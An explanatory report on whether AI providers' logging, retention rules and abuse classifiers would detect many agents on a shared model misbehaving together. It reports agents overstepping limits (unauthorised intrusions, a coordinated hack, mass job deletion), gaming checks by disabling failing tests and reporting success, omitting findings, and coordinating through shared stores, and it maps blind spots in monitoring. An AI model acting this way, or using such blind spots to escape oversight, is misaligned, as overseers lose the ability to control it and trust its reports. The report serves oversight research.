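# Would AI providers' usage monitoring notice coordinated misbehaviour by their own agents?

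## Monitoring users and monitoring the model

An AI provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. Providers forbid certain uses of their models. To enforce these rules, they keep records of use, run automated classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and employ teams of threat-intelligence investigators who trace organised abuse and shut down the accounts behind it. These teams report catching fraudsters, hackers, propagandists and spies.

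These models increasingly work as agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools that let it do things like run commands or call web services. It can do damage that its user never asked for. Because a provider runs the same model for many customers, a fault in the model can show up in many agents at once. The question is whether monitoring built to catch bad customers would notice if many agents began to misbehave together because of something in the model they share.

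### One model, many agents

A trained model is a file of numbers. The provider loads copies of it onto many machines and sends each request to whichever machine has room, so no copy belongs to any one customer. The provider tells customers apart by their account, which is their registration, and their API key, a secret string that their software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to serve and bill. Anyone who holds the key can use the model in that customer's name. An account may belong to one hobbyist or to a bank with thousands of employees and programs that use it.

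A session is one continuous run of an agent or conversation, with its own context, the text available to the model. Two sessions on the same model share no information unless something, such as a file, message or web page, carries text between them. A session can also start other sessions. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 technical report that it trains its frontier models to launch a small number of subagents, assign them parts of a task and exchange information with them through a dedicated tool. One request from one person can therefore start several agents.

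The fleet is all the agents running on the same model at a given time, across every customer and inside the provider. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes heavy use inside the company for coding, data generation and other agent work, beginning before the public release. It also says that Anthropic knows less about how outsiders use the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists several ways for outsiders to reach Claude models: the company's own products and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each customer sees only its own part of the fleet, so only the provider could be in a position to see all of it.

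### Where the harm starts

Harmful activity can occur on a provider's servers because a user wants it, an outsider has taken over a customer's access, or the model does it unprompted.

Misuse is harmful activity that a user intends and directs, even if AI agents do most of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation in which agents checked whether security products had detected the operation's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it. The human stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows. This is still misuse, because a person started the agents and wanted the result.

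In a hijacking, an outsider uses an innocent customer's account to cause harm. Anthropic also describes criminals who stole an API key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An outsider can do something similar without a key by planting text that a customer's agent will read and mistake for an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection.

Model-originated misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised activity that no user asked for and that comes from the model's own dispositions. Those dispositions need not be malicious. Anthropic counts innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as a possible source of sabotage risk, alongside dangerous goals that a model pursues persistently or occasionally. The category also includes a grey area, in which a user sets a legitimate task and the agent chooses forbidden means. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude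 models, instructed to carry out a cyberattack as an exercise, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents count as model-originated because the unauthorised access came from the model, not from the people who set the exercise.

According to Anthropic, each of those incidents involved a single Claude instance that did not try to coordinate with other agents. But groups of agents can also go wrong together, in two ways.

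Correlated behaviour means many agents doing the same thing because they share a model, without communicating. Suppose a model has learned in training to switch off any check it cannot pass. Agents at four hundred companies get stuck on a failing safety test at the same time, and each one, unaware of the others, disables the test and reports success. Each company would notice at most one odd lapse.

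Coordinated behaviour means agents adjusting their actions to one another through messages or shared files. Suppose thirty agents with unrelated jobs can all write to the same folder. One leaves a note asking for a password. Another finds the note and supplies it, and soon several agents are dividing up the work of entering a system that none of them has permission to enter. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents "coordinated a multi-day hack" of the AI hosting company Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

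Agents that run on the same model can fail together even when they exchange nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured this for ordinary failures, not for misbehaviour. Its experiments gave two agents the same missions and counted how often each broke the terms set for it. When both agents ran on one model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on about 14.6% of missions (roughly 0.394 × 0.372). Both failed on 36.3%, which means the second agent failed on about 92% of the missions where the first did.

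Agents on the same model tended to fail together even when they received the mission separately and never saw each other's output, so errors passed between agents cannot fully explain the pattern. The difficulty of the missions probably explains part of it, since agents from different vendors also tended to fail together, though less strongly. Even so, one agent's behaviour in a given situation seems to be a good guide to what others on the same model will do.

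The difference between correlation and coordination matters for detection because only coordination needs a channel. Anthropic rests part of its safety case on this. One Claude session could pass a plan to another through routes such as code and internal messages, but these carry plain text that monitors or employees may read. The company argues that if unusual material spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. That argument covers deployments with safeguards like Anthropic's internal ones, and it doesn't apply to correlated behaviour, where nothing spreads. Even misbehaviour that spreads gets little attention elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds no treatment of it in xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 or OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5.

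### What it takes to notice

"Noticing" covers four separate steps, and monitoring can fail at any of them.

Monitoring first requires a record of the activity. A provider's records of use (account details, volumes, prompts, outputs, tool calls) are called telemetry, and they are incomplete. A security blogger's summary of the company's own document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

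Second, something has to flag the activity as suspicious. Often this is an abuse classifier, an automated model that scores an exchange for signs of a forbidden use. The same summary describes a stretch from May 2025 to April 2026 in which traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the classifiers that block biological misuse. A setting had turned off both the classifiers and the logging of their flags. In this case, Anthropic could still run a classifier over the transcripts later because it had retained them. Missing flags can sometimes be recovered this way, but only if the activity was recorded.

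Third, a person or a system has to connect the flags. Anthropic tells its customers that espionage and data-extortion campaigns can be detected only when its classifiers can look across many requests. Flags are easier to connect when they trace back to one owner, such as a single account or stolen key. In the invented case of the four hundred disabled safety tests, the incidents share only the model, which millions of harmless sessions also use.

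Fourth, a person or an automated system has to read the evidence correctly and act on it, which can fail even after everything else has worked. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI responders followed an alert to agents using an internal software store as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### Two expectations

One view is that harmful actions look alike whoever intends them, so monitoring for misuse should also catch a misbehaving model. Richard Ngo argued for this in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on his research at OpenAI and which he offered as a provocation. People now use AI systems as tools, he said, but once the systems are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to go and do something by itself. A misused agent and a misaligned one (an agent acting on aims that its developers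 did not intend) will then behave identically "except for the very first bit", so much of the same monitoring can serve for both. Ngo also argued that a model that turns on its developers later poses nearly the same technical problem as one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger, and that an AI sending another a corrupting message resembles a human talking a model out of its rules.

Providers have made claims that fit this view. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its customer products would have flagged agents' outputs in the July evaluation as unsafe, and Anthropic says that its production safeguards would have added a layer of defence in its own incidents. Both claims call for caution because the agents at both companies had instructions to attack something. A classifier that looks for hacking would have flagged an agent that stayed within the exercise as readily as one that strayed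 outside it. OpenAI has better evidence from preliminary experiments with a model that reviews an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

The opposing view is that usage monitoring is designed to find misbehaving users and has no category for a misbehaving model. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators detect concerning activity, establish "what the actor was doing", identify the actor where possible, and ban the accounts. If the actor was Claude, the ban would cut off a blameless customer and leave the model running for everyone else.

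Anthropic's safety documents show the same division. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's policy on severe risks had so far come into force mainly for human misuse, with commitments on risks from the model's own behaviour still to come. When Anthropic assessed those risks for Opus 4.6, it left out threats in which humans play the central part. It also stated that it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users, beyond what users and researchers chose to report. As of February 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against misuse covered customers' agents, but its automatic monitors for sabotage covered only its own agents.

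Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most of its internal agent use, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month later, it named "both misuse and autonomous misbehavior" as risks of its strongest models. But the signals it names for its new customer monitoring are still the familiar ones: attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and stolen or leaked credentials.

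*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that official US usage defines an insider as someone who has authorised access and does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". By that definition a misaligned model is an insider, and the continuous monitoring that government agencies apply to staff ought to work on it. But most existing frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models, and monitoring programmes may never be applied to them.

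Much depends on where the misbehaviour started, which is Ngo's "very first bit". A break-in looks the same whoever started it. But deleting a batch of jobs is sabotage only if the user didn't want them deleted, and a monitor can tell only by comparing the action with the request. The origin also determines the remedy. A provider responds to misuse by banning the account, and to a stolen key by revoking it and warning the customer. If the fault is in the model, the provider needs to change or withdraw the model for everybody. Anthropic says that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to pull the model from key deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it far more closely. For that to happen, whoever reviews the evidence has to recognise that the attempts originated with the model.

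## What a provider can see of an agent's work

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks a coding agent why a nightly report has stopped arriving. The agent opens some files, runs a few commands, uses an outside service and says it has fixed the problem. Some of these steps pass through the provider's computers in full, and others never reach them. The records the provider keeps depend on how the insurer buys access.

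### One task, step by step

The agent's login or API key ties its work to an account with a registered name and payment details. The provider also sees the connection's network address, though for a business this is often the address of a shared company server. In its documentation for API customers, OpenAI groups account details, billing and usage statistics under "system data", which excludes the text of prompts and answers. Volume and timing also belong in this category, since a provider has to count what each customer uses to bill for it. Contracts that stop a provider from storing text don't restrict system data, so a provider has it for nearly every customer it serves directly.

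The prompt comes next. As well as the engineer's question, it usually contains standing instructions from whoever built the agent, a list of the tools the agent may use, and the text of any files it has opened. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider could also store everything the model writes, including the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The published terms are vague about whether reasoning is stored. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain content "such as prompts and responses", plus the results of classifiers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the company's strongest models and the terms for using them, refers to "prompts and model completions", and neither company's wording mentions reasoning.

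A model cannot run a command itself. It writes a tool call, a structured instruction such as a command to list the files in a folder. The agent's software carries out the instruction and puts the result into the next prompt. The provider therefore sees the command in the model's output and the result in the customer's next request. In many set-ups the software sends the whole conversation again at each step, so one late request may contain most of what an agent has done. A check that judges each request alone can then follow a single agent, but it cannot connect the work of two agents in different sessions.

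A provider can record more when more of an agent's work, including the commands it runs, happens on the provider's systems. OpenAI offers hosted containers, temporary computers on which an agent can run code, and deletes their contents when they expire. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. On machines like these, the provider could log a command's effects as well as its text. OpenAI's dedicated API for agents also stores an agent's saved state until the customer deletes it. That API is not available with zero data retention, a contract under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after processing.

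### Outside the record

The insurer's agent runs on the engineer's laptop, so the provider learns only what the software sends back. If the agent runs a script that prints "done", the provider receives only that word, whether the script changed one setting or ten thousand customer records. If the agent scheduled the script to run every night, it will keep running after the session ends, and the provider will see none of its later actions. The provider can't rely on the agent's closing summary for the missing information, because a model that has done something forbidden may leave it out.

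Messages between agents are harder to see, because each transcript holds only part of the exchange. If an agent posts a note on a public website and an agent at another company reads it, the text appears in the first agent's tool call and the second agent's tool result, but nothing connects the two transcripts. If the second agent runs on another company's model, the first agent's provider has only one of those transcripts. Only the website's owner has the whole thread, with its times and replies. OpenAI tells customers that anything an agent sends to an outside service falls under that service's own retention rules. This includes data sent to MCP servers, which connect a model to other companies' tools and data through a common standard.

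The software store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in June 2026 was internal, so OpenAI's responders could inspect it. A provider has no such access to a customer's shared folder or a third party's website.

### How long the record lasts

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limit for API traffic, but if a classifier flags an exchange, Anthropic may keep the exchange for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

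Long-term records therefore exist mainly for traffic that a classifier has already flagged. This is a problem for detecting misbehaviour that originates with the model, which may look harmless until somebody knows what to search for. Anthropic could recheck almost a year of its vendors' traffic because it had kept the transcripts, but it could go back only about a month with ordinary API traffic.

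Consumer apps often keep more. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep them for up to five years. To prevent misuse, OpenAI reserves the right in its European privacy policy to monitor anything users submit. It also uses outside firms to help review content, but shares only flagged content with their systems.

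Zero data retention removes most of this record for businesses that have it. OpenAI requires customers to get approval first, and it still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. A second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but still lets other features store it. Automated checks continue under zero retention, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the existing checks judge each interaction individually.

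In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring data logs for its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applies on every platform that offers them. Two months later OpenAI previewed a system for spotting patterns without that requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies.

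In practice the companies' policies are closer than that. Anthropic now lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, as a stopgap until its replacement system is ready. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. Under one version of this arrangement, it stores the text in encrypted form and only automated systems review it, unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, which is only for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read any text the classifiers flag.

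Outside testers often work under zero retention too. Anthropic uses that setting for external evaluations of its models where it can, so that the content of the tests isn't stored. If a model misbehaves in such a test, the evaluator may have the only transcript.

### Buying the model through a cloud platform

Many businesses get access to models through their existing cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through a service called Bedrock. AWS runs the models in its own accounts, which the model providers cannot access. In April 2026, AWS did not store prompts or outputs on Bedrock. It ran automated classifiers without human review, and a provider such as Anthropic could receive only summary figures from them.

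AWS has since introduced three retention modes. In the strictest, "none", AWS neither stores the text nor shares it with the provider, and it blocks requests to any model that requires retention. In the default mode, AWS may keep the text for safety purposes but does not share it with the provider. In the third, AWS may share the text with the provider. According to AWS's announcement, customers had to choose this third mode to use Fable 5 when it launched. By August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed the inputs and outputs of certain models to be stored.

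AWS and Anthropic have described the location of the shared data differently. Securosis, a security research firm, quoted AWS as warning at the June launch that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which also covers models released since, says the retained data stays in AWS or, for Google's cloud, with Google.

Customers can also prevent the provider from seeing any of their agents' work. InfoQ (2026) described a rule that lets a company forbid every Bedrock mode except "none" across all its accounts. The new requirement does not apply to older Claude models, so a company with this rule can run large numbers of agents on them without Anthropic receiving any transcripts.

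A third-party agent framework is software from another company that runs the agent's loop and calls the provider's model. That company may also keep its own logs, on its own terms. In *Bedrock*, a support thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Cursor's maker told a customer that the tool sends no data retention setting. The setting in the customer's cloud account applies instead.

The table compares the main channels. It leaves out the providers' own staff, whose agents fall under separate internal monitors.

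| Channel | Who holds the logs | For how long | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The provider | Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; Anthropic: up to 5 years if the user allows training | The provider's reviewers; OpenAI shares only flagged content with outside review firms |
| Provider's own coding agent (Claude Code) | Anthropic, or the cloud platform if the customer connects through Bedrock or Google Cloud | Follows the customer's plan, workspace or cloud setting | Follows the same plan or setting |
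| Direct API | The provider | OpenAI and Anthropic: up to 30 days by default; flagged exchanges at Anthropic up to 2 years | For its strongest models, Anthropic allows a small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag, and logs each access |
| API with zero data retention | The customer, if it keeps any; the provider has account and usage data | The provider keeps no text after processing, with narrow legal exceptions | The customer; the provider receives safety signals |
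| Cloud platform (Bedrock) | AWS, the provider, or nobody, depending on the mode and model | From nothing to at least 30 days for Anthropic's strongest models | The provider only if the customer has agreed to sharing |
| Third-party agent framework | The framework's maker and the customer, plus whoever supplies the model | The maker's terms, plus those of the channel behind it | Depends on both sets of terms |
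| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | As long as they choose | Whoever runs the model; its developer receives nothing |

Open weights are model files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In every other row, the provider or its cloud partner at least handles the text while the model is working.

### One account, thousands of agents

A company that sells an AI assistant to dentists might serve three thousand practices and send all their requests with one API key, so the provider sees one busy customer. It may not have the dentists' names, let alone names for the agents that work for them. OpenAI's system data includes profiles of people who use its services directly, such as a customer's staff, but the dentists have no direct relationship with OpenAI.

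Providers can link each request to one of a customer's users through an end-user identifier, a code that the customer's software attaches to the request. The code is typically a scrambled username or a random string, so the provider can tell users apart without learning who they are. If one dentist starts asking for malware, the provider can act against that user without cutting off the other practices.

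The code's usefulness depends on how the customer assigns it, though. A customer that puts the same code on every request looks like one very active user. Two companies will normally give the same person different codes, so the provider can't match them. The code also refers to a person, but an agent that runs every night on a schedule may have no person behind it, and an agent with five subagents may send all their requests under the same code. For misbehaviour that starts in the model, labels for the session, the agent and the agent that launched it would be more useful than a label for the user.

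Retention rules can also differ within a single company. OpenAI lets a customer set them by project and Anthropic by workspace, while Microsoft's cloud applies them by subscription. So the insurer's marketing agents might leave 30 days of transcripts while its claims agents leave none. Anthropic also lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their own business customers, so transcripts may be missing for customers one step removed from Anthropic. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. That can work against a dishonest dentist, but the assistant's maker is poorly placed to notice a fault that its agents share with those of every other company on the same model.

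### The case for keeping less

Customers have good reasons to object to logging. Their prompts contain medical files, bank records, legal advice and unreleased research, and much of this concerns people who never agreed to deal with an AI company. Anthropic consulted more than 100 businesses, and many of them work under rules about who may see such material and told it that any reviewer had to be one of their own people. If another firm stores the data, these businesses also have to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. A central store of every customer's transcripts would also be a tempting target for thieves.

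Cloud customers also complained about the new sharing requirement. Some had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the model's maker, and Securosis concluded that the requirement had turned this broker into a "passthrough."

The providers reply that monitoring requires stored text but far less human reading than people fear. Anthropic is introducing its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. Under these, the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send their flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, except that OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert. Other methods sort conversations into themes and show staff only the totals.

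Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and remote attestation (cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running) can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on such systems, also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design workable but hard to verify. He points out that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it stores some information, and that zero retention leaves the customer to investigate.

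The reply is convincing for a stolen API key, which the customer can recognise and cancel, but weaker for a fault in the model. If forty banks each received a flag about an agent that had exceeded its permissions, each could assume the problem was local, and Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether the company would count such flags across customers. OpenAI would be better placed to notice the same category of alert rising across many customers at once. One of the risks it gives as an example is an agent that carries on after being told to stop. But to find out why the alerts were rising, OpenAI would have to ask the customers for their transcripts, and they could refuse.

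### What would leave no record

When an agent runs on downloaded weights, the model's developer can't see what it does unless whoever runs the agent reports it. When the provider runs the model, it can still miss the harm if a script does the damage after the session ends, or if the software returns only a confirmation. The provider might have the command that started the script, but only if the contract allowed it to store the text.

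When agents coordinate through an outside service, the provider stores at most fragments of their conversation, and it stores none if they all work for customers with zero retention. Under ordinary retention terms, the provider can also lose the record of slow misbehaviour. If a model inserts a small weakness into a customer's code every few weeks and no classifier flags it, the provider will usually have deleted the first transcript before the third weakness appears.

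Whether a provider can see correlated behaviour depends largely on whether it changes how much the agents use. Suppose the four hundred agents that each switch off a failing safety test all work for companies with zero data retention. Switching off a test takes one short command. If the automated check lets it through, the provider keeps no text, and its billing records show nothing unusual. If the same fault had instead made the agents retry the test all night, use would have jumped on four hundred accounts at the same hour, but the usage figures would not have shown why.

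## Classifiers that score one exchange at a time

People can't read everything that passes through a large provider's models, so abuse classifiers screen it first. Each classifier scores an exchange, usually a prompt and the model's answer, on how likely it is to break a rule. In the example of the four hundred disabled safety tests, the agents' command goes unnoticed because its score stays low, which is a result of how developers build these classifiers.

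### From a policy to a score

To build a classifier, staff first write a policy describing in ordinary language what the model must not help with and what it may. A policy on biological weapons might forbid advice on making a virus spread more easily but allow a school lesson on how vaccines work.

The developers then need many examples of both forbidden and permitted conversations. Real forbidden conversations are rare, so for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers generated synthetic ones from the policy, which they call a constitution. They also used large pools of harmless prompts and answers to teach the classifier what to allow. When a new threat appears, they can amend the policy and generate new examples.

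Training on these examples produces a model that scores exchanges, and someone must then choose the threshold score at which an exchange is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent people. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

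When a classifier flags an exchange, the provider can block the answer, log the exchange, or send it to a stronger classifier or a person. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models have requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft blocked as they arrive. Security work that both attackers and defenders do is harder to judge from the request, so Anthropic sends the riskier part of it through a programme that verifies defenders.

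Developers correct a classifier by first revising its policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such revision. The company described harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research while flagging far fewer harmless requests. A provider would have to take much the same steps to cover a new kind of misbehaviour by the model, and it could not begin until somebody had recognised and described that misbehaviour.

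### Reading the prompt, the answer and the model's activations

The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that read the prompt and one that read the answer as the model wrote it. Together they refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the computing cost, which made the system hard to use widely.

The second classifier also received the answer without the question. "Warm it slowly, then add the second ingredient" could come from a recipe or from instructions for making a chemical weapon. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then repeatedly checks the prompt and answer together as the answer is generated. They paid people to try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions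 with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

By that count, testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at less than half the rate they did in the older design. But the comparison rests on only two vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier and thirteen in the older design. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four in the same number of queries, so chance could explain the difference.

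The exchange classifier also took a lot of compute to run. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a model about a third of its size in front of it. The smaller model screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one. It can raise frequent false alarms, since a flag only leads to a second check.

They saved more computation by using probes. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probability of harm at a given token (a word or piece of a word) is σ(w·a + b), where *a* is the list of activations, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

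During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over a run of consecutive tokens so that it doesn't flag a conversation over one odd word. They also found that probes and separate classifiers each detect signals the other misses, so combining them works better than using either alone. In their final system, one probe scores all traffic, and a probe combined with a separate classifier scores whatever the first probe passes on. They tested this system on production traffic in shadow mode, where it scores exchanges without blocking any.

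| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Traffic flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.38% of production traffic (2025 original) | 23% on top of the guarded model (2025 original) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | Set to 0.1% on WildChat | About 50% more than the separate pair |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | Second stage set to 0.1% on WildChat | Under a fifth of the exchange classifier's |
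| Cascade with probes | Lowest rate of the four | 0.05% of production traffic | Under a fortieth of the exchange classifier's |

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. But the vulnerability counts measure how much work an attacker must do, and can't be converted into the share of harmful exchanges the classifier catches. They also matter less when the model itself misbehaves, because a model that cuts corners may not be trying to get past a classifier. Whether the classifier flags that behaviour depends mainly on whether its developers trained it to.

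### General-purpose judges

A provider can give a general language model some rules and a transcript and ask it for a score. This requires no classifier training, and the provider can change the rules by editing the prompt. This kind of judge takes more compute than a probe, since it may have to reread the conversation after every message.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups, most of them judges of this kind, on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, the user was innocent and a tool returned a planted instruction. The paper measured how much harm each judge caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

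With Google's Gemma 4 as the judge, detection depended heavily on how the judge's task was worded. When asked to read the whole conversation and rate the intent of the tasks, the judge caught 96% of the split-up requests but was close to useless on planted instructions. There, given one harmful and one harmless transcript, it scored the harmful one higher only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and no threshold could bring its false alarm rate below 63%. When asked to read the same text but rate the agent's latest action, it caught 94% of the split-up requests and 99.7% of the planted instructions.

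The test's design helps explain this. The harmless transcripts also contained a planted instruction, but the agent ignored it. Both groups therefore contain the same alarming text and differ only in what the agent did, so a judge that reacts to the text can't tell them apart.

Even the judges that rated actions had trouble with timing. On split-up requests, their first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment but before the harm was complete in only 33% to 50% of cases. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Judges running on most of the models also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider that counted such flags to find misbehaving agents would also pick out many that had behaved well.

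In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) focus more on misbehaviour that no user requests. They paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless answers to the same tasks and gave them to 22 models to judge. Some examples break explicit rules, such as a limit on file permissions. In others, a model gives up a correct answer because of a hint in the prompt, or exploits a loophole in how its work is graded.

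Models that missed less misbehaviour generally raised more false alarms, and open-source models missed more than proprietary ones. Yang and colleagues then trained a small open model on 153,581 examples to test whether learning from obvious misbehaviour would help it detect subtler kinds. It improved mostly on misbehaviour like that in its training data, but not reliably on new strategies.

The test may also overstate how well the judges perform. For the loophole cases, Yang and colleagues kept only examples where two experts agreed that the model was gaming the task. A provider's real traffic would also include doubtful cases, where experts can't tell gaming from incompetence.

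### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it would correctly flag 90 exchanges and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is dm / (dm + f(1 − m)), where *m* is the malicious share of traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. When *m* is one in 100,000, better detection hardly raises this share. Even if a classifier caught all 100 malicious exchanges, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

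The measured systems are far from that. If the classifier flagged 0.05% of all traffic, as the best system from Cunningham and colleagues did, it would raise about 5,000 flags a day, of which at most 2% could be right. At the 10% limit in the tests by Pramod and colleagues, it would raise a million false alarms a day.

A second stage can remove most of the false alarms, but it can also discard true ones. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's agents. It cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. A filter that strong would reduce the 10,000 false flags in the example to about 54. If it lost half of the true flags, 45 would remain. Staff could read those 99 flags in a day, and nearly half would be right, but the system would miss 55 of the 100 malicious exchanges.

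False positives matter less if the provider only wants to block dangerous answers, since it can accept 10,000 mistaken refusals among 10 million exchanges. But blocking one action doesn't fix a fault in the model. Somebody has to read the flagged exchange and work out why the agent acted as it did, and they have little reason to pick that exchange over thousands of others unless the provider can combine the flag with other signals.

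### An agent with no malicious user

Some of these classifiers should work on a misbehaving model. If an agent starts stealing passwords, a classifier that scores actions can flag the theft whether a user asked for it or the agent did it unprompted. OpenAI's claim that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face runs depends on this.

The planted-instruction tests offer some support, since the user in them is innocent. The strongest evidence comes from the simplest judge, which saw only the agent's current message and not the planted text, yet caught 82% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% limit. This suggests that a judge can detect a harmful action without seeing a culprit, at least when the action is as blatant as those in the test. However, the transcripts were synthetic, and one model wrote all of the agents' messages.

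These classifiers are much less likely to notice misbehaviour when each action looks ordinary. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the only backups. The exchange has nothing to do with biological weapons and the command is routine, so classifiers for biological weapons and hacking would probably not flag it. Because an exchange classifier reads both the request and the response, it could in principle learn to detect an agent going beyond what its user asked. It would need a policy that forbids this and enough examples of it, but the policies described so far list dangerous subjects and forms of attack.

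The categories can leave out even well-known failures. Two of the systems that Pramod and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, are guard models, ready-made classifiers that take a policy and output "safe" or "unsafe". Neither had a category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction, although researchers had studied such attacks for years.

Quietly bad work is even harder to catch. An agent asked to find security holes in a program might report three and leave out a fourth. The report contains nothing forbidden, so to flag the omission, a judge would have to redo the work and find the fourth hole itself. The judge might learn from the agent's reasoning that the omission was deliberate, but only if the agent mentioned it there and the judge had been told to look.

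Anthropic is widening its detection, though still with attackers in mind. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues wrote that the company was developing signals for long chains of autonomous steps and for operations carried out through connected tools. Their risk score for accounts adds its components because multiplying by an intent of zero would hide cases they want to see, such as a beginner who accidentally produces a working attack program while experimenting with a coding agent. The same reasoning would apply to an agent whose user meant no harm, as long as what it produced was recognisably dangerous.

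### Traffic the classifiers did not cover

Everything so far assumes that the classifier is running. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover the platforms its outside contractors used, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access in that period and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many of the vendors could not have screened out a would-be weapons maker.

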